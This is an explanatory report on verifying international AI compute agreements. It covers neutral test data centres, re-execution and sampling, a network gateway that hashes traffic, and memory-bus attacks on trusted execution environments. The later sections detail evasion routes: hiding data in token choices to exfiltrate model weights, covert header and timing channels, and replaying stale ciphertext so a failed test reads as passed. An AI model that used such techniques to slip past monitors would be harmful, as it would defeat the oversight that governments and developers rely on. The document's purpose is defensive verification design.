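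Gloria Z suggests testing what is in a GPU's memory. The Verifier asks for a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights, and a GPU that has to fetch them from elsewhere will answer too late. A correct answer on time shows that the weights were in memory at that moment, but other data could have been there too. If the declared model fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, a smaller model can fit in the remaining 20. Baker and colleagues mention a stricter test in which the Verifier uploads enough data to fill most of the memory and asks for it back, though that would presumably interrupt the Prover's work.

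Gloria Z hopes that combining these methods will cover each one's gaps, since a cheat would have to fake the certificates, the power readings and the answers to random challenges so that they all agree. Re-execution, in which the Verifier reruns a sample of declared jobs, would add another check. This seems promising for catching thousands of undeclared chips, but the measurement errors are larger than the signal from a hundred. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems that still have no settled design.

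### Chips that nobody declared

None of these methods can find a data centre that the Verifier does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. One automated classifier detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container and could do as much computing as the hidden 1 per cent in Gloria Z's example.

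Those figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody were. Sales records help set an upper limit. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

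New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues also discuss compliance-locked chips, which stop working, or slow down drastically, unless they regularly receive a signed licence. A stolen or smuggled chip would soon become useless unless its owner could break the lock, but chips already in circulation don't have one.

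### The other five layers

Workload certificates and compliance locks belong to what Baker and colleagues call the on-chip layer, one of six possible layers of verification.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Certificates from the chips | Owners or manufacturers may compromise the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The most useful connections are very hard to tap |
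| Analog sensors, with re-execution | Power use and repeated samples of work | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

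The on-chip layer potentially offers the most precise evidence, because verifiers using the other layers have to infer what a chip did. It also has the worst security problem, since the same chip does the work and reports on it. Making the reporting more secure may mean delaying or replacing the whole product.

In principle, each layer could cover all four subgoals, so a cheater would have to defeat all six layers. If the layers were independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. Layers can also protect one another. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues in an interview that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several people to sign off, any of whom could report a plan to add a backdoor.

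The layers are unlikely to be fully independent. Disguised code could get past both the certificates and the re-execution of sampled jobs. The three layers that rely on people could all fail if a state confined a violation to a small, loyal team. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation may leave fewer people who know enough to report anything. They also concede that compliance locks are only partly independent of the other methods for finding hidden data centres, because someone must first locate the factories and older clusters.

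### Safeguards against the Verifier

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation, and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. Compliance locks carry the greatest danger of this kind, because anyone who can withhold licences can shut down another country's data centres.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, a small prototype of such control that lets a model's owner lease it to a customer who runs it on their own hardware. The model sits in an Intel SGX enclave, which needs permission from the owner's server before every query. If the owner turns off that server, the model stops answering. This may be reasonable in a contract between two companies, but a government would be far less likely to accept it from a rival, which is why Ansari considers remote shutdown politically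 speculative.

One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to approve decisions together. If all of them must sign every licence renewal, any one of them can cripple another's chips by refusing. If all of them must agree to a shutdown, the country that broke the rules can veto it. A majority vote avoids both problems but leaves each country dependent on the others' goodwill. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such arrangements in detail.

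Baker and colleagues offer a version in which a small set of the Prover's own chips issues the licences and the Verifier monitors all communication with them. The Verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one. The Prover could keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. Rivals seem more likely to accept this than a shared off-switch, though they would have to punish violations by other means, such as sanctions.

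Other safeguards limit what a Verifier can learn. Tests would run in a TEE or a similarly protected system, and the two sides would agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask staff. Baker and colleagues write that better lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

They would also restrict verification to very large clusters, which would keep inspectors away from universities, small companies and people's own computers. That protection may weaken as algorithms improve, because developers will need less computing to reach the same capability and a treaty would have to lower its thresholds to keep covering it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would already monitor clusters equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back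 a particular capability indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against them.

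## A neutral data centre for checking secret workloads

Somebody has to test the data behind a workload certificate to find out whether the data break a rule. A Prover would not want to send the data to a building that the Verifier controls, and the Verifier would have little reason to trust tests run in the Prover's building. In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a third building, which both sides would construct, inspect and guard together.

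Harack and colleagues start from an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing. Nobody else can tell what the Prover's computers did, but the Prover can prove it "exactly and completely", at a time and place of its choosing. Completeness is again the hard part. No existing system meets the full standard, and they offer their scheme as an approximation.

### From commitment to verdict

The scheme needs two data centres. The Prover trains and runs its models in one, on its own territory. The other is in a neutral country and runs the tests.

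1. As the Prover's machines work, hardware that both sides have inspected produces commitments to the code, the model's weights, the inputs and the outputs. The Verifier receives the commitments, and the Prover keeps the data.
2. Later, the Verifier selects some of the commitments.
3. The Prover encrypts the matching data and sends them to the neutral data centre. The Verifier sends its tests, also encrypted.
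4. Machines in the neutral data centre hash the Prover's data and compare the result with the commitments.
5. The machines run the tests inside a TEE. Both sides learn the verdict, and the facility deletes the data.

Both sides can read the code that runs the tests, but the Verifier may keep the test material secret, as the auditors did in the Gemini trial. The scheme works only for rules that software can check. On its own, it also cannot cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send or receive hidden data through them. This excludes many current AI systems, which search the web and call other programs as they work.

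Some questions may need human judgement, at least until better automated tests exist. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor could examine material that the Prover had agreed to show, then send out a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. Because an operator cannot wipe an assessor's memory as it can a computer's, assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for several years. The most extreme version would have them live in a sealed facility for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases, but would keep it in reserve for a dispute that might otherwise end the agreement.

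### Two sources of commitments

The commitments have to come from equipment that the Prover can't manipulate. One option is to use the confidential computing features of AI chips, which let a chip attest to the code it is running and produce commitments to the data. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have these features, so governments could introduce this option fairly quickly. But it would leave out older chips, and the Verifier would have to trust the manufacturer.

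The other option is to place devices on the network that hash the data passing between groups of chips, or between the data centre and the outside world. The AI chips can then be old or untrustworthy. Harack and colleagues think that such devices might take several months of focused work to design, build and install, compared with several years for a new feature in AI chips.

The network devices would also be easier to inspect than advanced chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying a sample doesn't help, because there is no known way to prove that another chip is identical to it. A network device can use simpler chips from an older production process, which the two sides could examine or manufacture together. However, chips working on the same job exchange too much traffic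 for recording all of it to be practical. The devices would probably have to sit at the edge of each group of chips and record only what goes in and out.

Using both options would give the Verifier two roots of trust, and anyone cheating would have to make the two sets of commitments agree. But combining them means the neutral facility needs the keys that encrypted the traffic, so that it can match the network's hashes to readable data. If those were the permanent keys in the chips' hardware, the Prover would have to reveal the secrets that protect all its other work. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each job may need its own temporary key.

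### Rerunning the work

A matching hash shows that the Prover supplied the data it committed to, but not that the declared model produced the declared answer. The facility can check that by re-execution, which means running the declared model on the same input and comparing the result with the declared answer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this would work with hashes of network traffic. Suppose that each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and another with 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the Verifier challenges that hash, the Prover has to send both prompts and both answers, and the facility has to recreate the 150 packets bit for bit.

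For the facility, Cankaya and colleagues point to a 2026 report by Tlaie Boria on using confidential computing to rerun challenged work, with attestation and controls on what leaves the facility. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar arrangement for outside evaluators who need to see a model's internal computations. A standard interface would give them signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information they could take out. This design addresses distrust between companies and evaluators, but two rival states would also have to agree on whose hardware to trust.

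Re-execution is difficult because two honest runs of the same model can give different answers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so they round after each step, and the order of the steps affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

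A language model does billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but occasionally two possible next tokens have almost equal scores and a rounding error decides between them. Everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. *DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

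### Telling noise from cheating

One solution is to measure how far an answer departs from the expected one and allow for a normal amount of noise. Karvonen and colleagues make this easier by fixing the random numbers that a model uses when it chooses its words. The provider and the Verifier agree on a seed, a starting value from which both can generate the same random numbers. For each possible token *i*, the model calculates

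z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's own score for the token, g_i is a random number from the shared seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is. The model outputs the token with the highest z. The Verifier feeds the whole finished text through its own copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

divergence = highest z − z of the token that the provider reported

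The divergence is zero if both sides chose the same token, and small if rounding changed the choice between two close candidates. A different model or setting tends to produce larger or more frequent divergences, which the Verifier can detect by averaging over many tokens. Checking a finished text is also faster than writing it, often three to five times as fast, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

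In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect one that had compressed only the model's working memory of the text.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which exposed the 4-bit compression after two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A cheater could produce different text, run it through the declared model, and submit a matching fingerprint.

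The results were weaker when the two sides used different hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard average could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0. Either matching the hardware or giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this.

A tolerance for noise also gives a Prover somewhere to hide messages. Whenever two tokens would both pass the check, the Prover can choose the one that encodes its next bit of secret data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token. That sounds negligible, but a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second. A one-terabyte model could leave the building in less than three days. (This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer.)

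More recent work tries to remove the need for a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that widely used inference software gives results that a Verifier can reproduce to the last bit, as long as the Prover has recorded the right information. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists what to record:

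- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the chip used
- how the Prover divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chip processed together

Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. The Prover must also avoid operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

The Verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU, for both training and inference. Rounding errors are then useful evidence, because an undeclared change to the chips or software may change them.

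Exact re-execution seems the better goal for a treaty, because it would close the hidden channel and remove most arguments about what counts as noise. It is not ready for the largest models, since Cankaya demonstrated the emulator on a model with 4 billion parameters and had not tried to make it fast. A Verifier that has fewer answers to check can accept a slower emulator.

### How many checks are enough

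Rerunning everything could take a second data centre as large as the first, so the Verifier would check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of the Prover's records are false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Number of checks | If 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false |
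|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 96% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. Cankaya's overview gives the example of a company with 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,200 requests a day, roughly one in five million, would still have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the company if it misreported 0.1 per cent of its requests.

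This result assumes that the Prover commits to the records before the Verifier chooses which ones to check, and cannot predict that choice. It also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detected false records only half the time, 3,200 checks would catch 0.1 per cent misreporting with a probability of about 80 per cent.

Honest records must also pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues report their results at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest samples. At that rate, 3,200 checks of an honest Prover would produce about 32 false alarms. The Verifier could set a stricter threshold or follow up each alarm with a longer test, but either would require more data from the Prover.

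The formula also assumes that cheating is widespread. If one forbidden request is hidden among a million legitimate ones, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling therefore suits a rule against large-scale training better than a rule against ever asking a model for a particular piece of information.

Finally, the sample can contain only work that left a record. If a cluster did undeclared work and stored the results inside the building, the network devices at the edge might have nothing to hash. A Verifier would need separate evidence of how busy the chips were, and getting it is the unsolved problem of completeness again.

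### Inspecting and watching the buildings

Both data centres need inspection, because a hidden cable or transmitter would let data bypass the recording devices. Harack and colleagues borrow from nuclear arms control, in which inspectors have long checked buildings and equipment and monitored entrances. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans, identify the machines and trace the connections. They would visit often at first, and later when the Prover wanted to replace equipment, when the Verifier demanded a visit, and at random.

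Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors could detect anybody opening a machine. The two sides would install and monitor these together. But sensors can also leak secrets. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a GPU even if it is using confidential computing, though totals over longer periods are much safer. A precisely timed recording of a loud noise could help an enemy locate a secret military site. Harack and colleagues suggest treating detailed sensor readings like any other sensitive data, and analysing them only inside a protected system.

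The Verifier could also send each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, leaving the Prover little time to tamper with a chip unnoticed. But AI chips often break, so a missed reply would not prove tampering. Cankaya and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 interruptions in 54 days.

Small electronics make this harder than it was during the Cold War. Inspectors have to rule out every device that could send a signal, and somebody could bring in a tiny transmitter later, perhaps on a small drone. Cankaya proposes that guards or sensors continuously watch the entrances, the cables of the monitoring equipment, and any radio signals or sounds coming from the servers. Inspectors would examine other parts only occasionally, by random sampling.

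Cankaya would not rely on inspection to show that a rival's chip is safe. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. An attacker can also build a replica of the whole monitoring system and practise on it in secret, so inspectors may face only attacks that worked reliably in rehearsal.

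### Where it would stand and how a country could leave

Each side would prefer to have the neutral data centre on its own territory, where it could more easily protect its data, but the other side would then worry about theft. Guards from both countries could control the building, much as a state protects its embassy abroad, but the host could still seize it by force. Harack and colleagues think the best choice is probably to put the data centre in a country not closely aligned with either side, and to use locks and procedures that let nothing in or out unless both sides agree.

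The host would gain little power over the others, since the facility would only run tests. Building several facilities in different countries would reduce that power further and let them check one another's results. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if it feared an attack. This would protect secrets in an emergency, but either side could use it to stop verification at any moment. An agreement would need to specify what happens after a wipe, because otherwise a country that expected to fail a test could wipe the devices and claim to have seen a threat.

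A country that left the agreement would lose access to the neutral facility but keep its own data centres and the chips in them, so the loss might not be much of a deterrent. Harack and colleagues suggest gradually moving some ordinary AI work into neutral data centres too, so that any country that left would risk losing the chips it had placed there. Tests could also run in the same data centre as the work they were checking, so the data would not have to be moved.

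The countries could reassure one another by moving their chips in equal steps. Even so, governments seem unlikely to place many of their most valuable chips where a third country could seize them, at least until the arrangement has worked for some time with less important ones.

### Could it work within a few years?

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify detailed rules about computing in data centres. They expect that five years of serious effort could make it possible, and elsewhere speak of "a few years". They base this view on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers might train large models across many small data centres, algorithms might improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military uses of AI.

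The estimate depends on governments wanting an agreement enough to pay for the equipment and accept inspectors. It also depends on engineers either designing the network devices or showing that confidential computing can withstand a capable state, and on the two sides making the neutral data centre secure. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call the success or failure of such facilities a major crux for the future of AI verification.

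Harack (*AI Verification*, 2026) argues that existing confidential computing is probably good enough for checking commercial models. For state secrets, he warns that it might be foolhardy to assume it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break it. The timetable is therefore much more credible for agreements about commercial AI than for ones that include military systems.

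Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that rival states should try to build a processor that both can trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on trusted electronics and, in Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a serious objection to a neutral data centre that relies on one TEE, because both sides' secrets would all depend on a chip that at least one of them did not make.

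Cankaya instead proposes running the tests at the Prover's own site, so that confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster. Optical splitters, simple pieces of fused glass that inspectors can examine under a microscope, would send the same inputs to all three clusters. A result could leave the site only if the clusters agreed, and the Prover would see everything that was sent.

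Each cluster could still use fast commercial GPUs for the heavy calculations. A small, simple computer would give the GPUs the inputs but withhold the Prover's declared answer, then compare their output with that answer. A compromised GPU would therefore not have the answer it needed to fake. A malicious cluster could leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the two sides would have to limit the number of unexplained disagreements.

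This design avoids the dispute over a host country, but it needs a heavily guarded test facility in every monitored data centre. Cankaya points out that each additional facility is another place where secrets could leak, and leaves open whether a few shared facilities would be better. A neutral data centre with three separate clusters might combine the strengths of both proposals, though encrypted data would have to leave the Prover's site.

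In either location, the parties must still decide what to do when a check fails. A mismatch could mean that the Prover cheated, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or that the test software had a bug. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms could soon destroy the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, a cheating Prover can blame faulty equipment. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual errors before the system goes into service and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by establishing whether the cause was an error or cheating. Nobody has yet worked out such a procedure for AI.

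## A gateway that records a data centre's traffic

A neutral data centre can test only data that the Prover has already committed to, so someone has to build equipment that makes those commitments. Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their Secure Gateway Device hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre through its network cables, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor.

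The gateway is a type of network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are ordinary products. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange uses 60 devices from one manufacturer to record and timestamp its network traffic. Under an AI treaty, however, the party being inspected owns the building and has secrets that the inspectors' tap must not leak.

### Where it sits and what the Verifier receives

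Requests to an AI service usually arrive encrypted. A server at the front of the data centre decrypts them and passes them to the machines that run the model. The gateway sits between that server and those machines, where it can record requests and answers in readable form. If the company also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the ciphertext, and the Prover keeps the keys so that a test facility can decrypt the traffic later. A large site would probably have many small gateways.

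Data travel in packets, each with a payload that holds part of a request or answer and a header that holds addresses and other delivery details. The gateway hashes the payloads in groups and sends the hashes to the Verifier over a separate optical fibre. It sends nothing else, not even a timestamp, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. Both sides instead record when each hash arrives. The Prover stores the traffic in case the Verifier challenges a hash.

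The two sides must agree on how many packets each hash covers. One hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean rerunning a month of work. Very small groups threaten the Prover's secrecy. If a hash covered a single token, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary to find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess sequences of nearly seven tokens within a month, if it tried only the 1,000 most likely continuations at each step. They suggest sending ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

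### Removing places to hide a message

Hashing the payloads would not reveal a message hidden in the headers. For example, a computer opening a connection can pick any port number from a range of about 28,000, so a Prover could use the choice to send nearly 15 bits with every connection. The gateway therefore contains an active warden, which overwrites such fields in every packet. It sets padding to zero, replaces port numbers and similar values with random ones, and keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right computer.

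The new values have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack a connection. If one side chose them alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides produce them jointly with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's machine picks a string of bits and sends the other a commitment to it. Both machines reveal their strings only after exchanging commitments. They then combine the strings with XOR, which gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the Prover picked 1011 and the Verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101.

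The result is random as long as at least one side chooses its bits at random. The commitments stop either side from waiting to see the other's bits before choosing its own. The machines prepare these random numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so no packet has to wait for one to be generated.

A Prover could also signal by varying the gaps between packets, so the warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The Prover could signal through packet order too, since ten packets from ten connections can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode 21 bits. Cankaya and colleagues point out that most earlier research considered a single stream of traffic, whereas a Prover controls every stream leaving its building. They propose fixing how many packets each connection sends in a given period and the order in which connections take turns.

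### Glass instead of a trusted chip

The Verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, but the Prover has good reason to suspect that this processor sends more than hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover an exact copy of the data sent. Since the Prover also has the original traffic, it can compute the hashes itself and compare them with that copy.

The copy might not reveal a message hidden in the precise timing or wavelength of the light, so the hashes also pass through a box that the Prover controls. This box turns the light into electrical signals and sends out fresh light on its own schedule. Because the box could alter the hashes, a second splitter sends a copy of its output back to the Verifier's processor. Both sides also monitor the warden through splitters, and they can tell whether it used the agreed random numbers because they know what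 those numbers are.

Each side then has to trust only its own processors and some optical parts with no circuits in them. Rival states seem much more likely to accept this than a shared chip. It is less clear what should happen when the two sides' equipment gives different results. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems, along with how to install and power the taps.

### Storage, cost and delay

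Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. Chat services often send each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, which would bring the traffic to 40 gigabytes per second. Storing a year of it would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives at early 2026 prices, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the site's cost. The Verifier would need 200 petabytes if every packet had its own hash, but only about 1.3 petabytes if each hash covered 150 packets. The estimates are deliberately high, since the Prover could compress the data or rebuild the wrappers when needed.

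Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would exchange about 600 gigabits per second with the outside world. Even with 100 times that traffic, the taps would need only about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers. These would cost $885,000, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. The $885,000 covers materials for the taps but not the labour of installing and guarding them.

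The delay should also be tolerable. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, the warden holds packets for up to 10 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token. The buffer makes the whole answer arrive slightly later, but the delay doesn't add up from token to token, so a person reading the answer would hardly notice.

Nobody has built the gateway. The paper is a design specification, and its Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. Some of the parts have been built to run at full speed, including an active warden that researchers at Rice University made from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably require a warden wired directly into a programmable chip, with no software to attack, but Cankaya reports that nobody has made one.

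Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. This seems plausible for the trial they have in mind, which uses one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. Convincing two hostile states that the device is secure would surely take longer.

### What can still get out

The gateway makes hidden communication harder without eliminating it. The estimates below are for a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity.

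| Where a Prover could hide data | Countermeasure | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| Free fields in headers | The warden overwrites them | None, if the warden covers every such field |
| Number and order of packets | The warden fixes both | Some, through opening and closing connections |
| Faked hardware failures | The Verifier looks for unusual failure rates | About 1 kilobit per day |
| Wording of the model's answers | Re-execution limits the choice of words | Up to 40 megabits per second |
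| Prompts and files coming in | None | No limit |

The failure estimate assumes 96 genuine breakdowns a day. Each one cuts off an answer, and the Prover could encode 13 bits by choosing where the answer stops.

The wording of answers is by far the largest outgoing channel, because re-execution has to tolerate small rounding differences. Exact re-execution would close it. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released with its V4 model in April 2026, which makes results independent of batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. They also suggest that the warden could add just enough noise to the model's scores for each token to mask the rounding differences. This would add only microseconds per token, but nobody has shown that it works.

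Some outgoing data, such as GPU temperatures and fan speeds, have no correct value to compare with. The gateway hashes these readings but does not erase them, so an agreement would have to limit how many may leave.

Cankaya roughly estimates that, even with good controls on all these channels, about 100 bits per second could still escape, and says the estimate needs testing against a real data centre's traffic. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take some 2,500 years, but about a megabyte, as much text as a long novel, could get out every day. The gateway might therefore stop a state from removing a secretly trained model, but not from using that model inside the data centre and sending out short answers.

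### Work that never leaves the building

Like any device at the edge of a site, the gateway records what enters and leaves, not what the chips compute. Instructions for a secret job are easy to send in, because prompts, images and files can contain almost anything. The warden could in principle reword prompts without changing their meaning, but Cankaya and colleagues warn that this might make the model's answers worse.

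Taps on the connections inside the building could provide some evidence of what the chips are doing. Cankaya estimates that taps on links to storage would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the site's total cost, and taps on optical links between AI chips 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The taps between chips would record only random samples and could miss much of the traffic. A single group of Google's AI chips can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough to complete a frontier training run without sending its traffic through a tap placed between groups. The links inside NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks are copper, so an optical splitter cannot copy their traffic. Tapping them would require help from the companies that make the networking chips.

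The Prover must also have no way to move data around the gateway. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the possible routes. It describes an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick. Power cables, cooling pipes and vibrations in the floor can carry data too, and somebody could walk out with a drive.

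The survey proposes metal enclosures, filters on power cables, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections. These are meant to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, since blocking every bit would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak out. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Guards would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. These figures come from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the defences together.

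### Combining the gateway with chip attestation

Attestation depends on an honest chip maker, keys that the Prover cannot extract, and sound firmware. The gateway depends instead on each side's own equipment, splitters that only split light, and guards and sensors that stop data from leaving the building by any other route.

Because these assumptions differ, one successful attack is unlikely to defeat both methods. For example, a Prover that steals an attestation key still has to get data past the gateway, and hiding a radio transmitter to bypass the gateway would not let it forge a chip's signature.

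Certificates from the chips could also account for work that never leaves the building, which the gateway would miss. The gateway, in turn, could expose false certificates. Suppose a Prover uses a stolen key to certify that 10,000 chips spent the night answering customers, when they were training a secret model. The gateway would have recorded too few answers to match. To make up the difference, the Prover would need a night's worth of answers that the declared model would really have given, and producing them would take much of the computing it was trying to divert.

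Encryption can make the two methods conflict. The test facility needs the keys to any encrypted traffic, but Cankaya notes that if those keys exist only inside TEEs, even the servers' owner may not be able to supply them. Private AI services such as Apple's and WhatsApp's would pose this problem at the gateway as well, since only the protected servers can decrypt requests. The attested software would need a way to release old keys to a test facility without exposing users' messages to anyone else.

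Both methods would also be weakened if guards let somebody tamper with the servers, since an intruder could extract keys and install a transmitter in one visit. Baker and colleagues think external devices would best suit the early stages of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing matters less. Later, a Verifier will need the greater precision that secure chips could offer.

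## Memory-bus attacks from Battering RAM to DDRop

A Verifier can rely on evidence from a chip only if the machine's owner cannot make the chip produce false evidence. Between September 2025 and September 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that violated this condition on servers with Intel or AMD processors: Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a stick of memory. It can record or interfere with traffic on the memory bus, the wires that connect the two.

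Memory-bus attacks were already known in 2020, when *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that someone listening to the bus could see which memory addresses a protected program used. Equipment of that kind cost around $170,000, according to a conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) that summarises TEE.fail. Companies that relied on TEEs could therefore argue that such attacks were practical only in a well-equipped laboratory. The equipment for each of the new attacks costs about $1,000 or less.

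### Repeated ciphertexts and stale data

When a server TEE encrypts data on their way to memory, the ciphertext depends on a secret key, the physical address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

This is deterministic encryption, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Because the address is one of the inputs, the same data have different ciphertexts at different addresses. But if a program writes an earlier value to the same address again, the earlier ciphertext reappears. Suppose a testing program keeps its latest result at address 500. The traffic might look like this, with invented ciphertexts.

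| Write | Value stored at address 500 | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 7F3A |
| 2 | Fail | C21D |
| 3 | Pass | 7F3A |

Someone watching the bus can't decrypt 7F3A, but can see that the first and third results were the same. If they know that the first model passed, they also know that the third one did. They can build a dictionary for that address this way. The method works well when there are only a few possible values, but it doesn't work on long random values that never repeat.

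Server TEEs also lack freshness, the guarantee that a read from memory returns the latest value written there. If an attacker blocks the second write in the table, address 500 still holds 7F3A, which decrypts normally, so the program reads "Pass" for a model that failed. A check for altered ciphertext would not detect this, because the old ciphertext is intact.

A counter that changes with every write would solve both problems. The same value would then give a new ciphertext each time, and an old ciphertext would no longer match the current count. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's original SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write.

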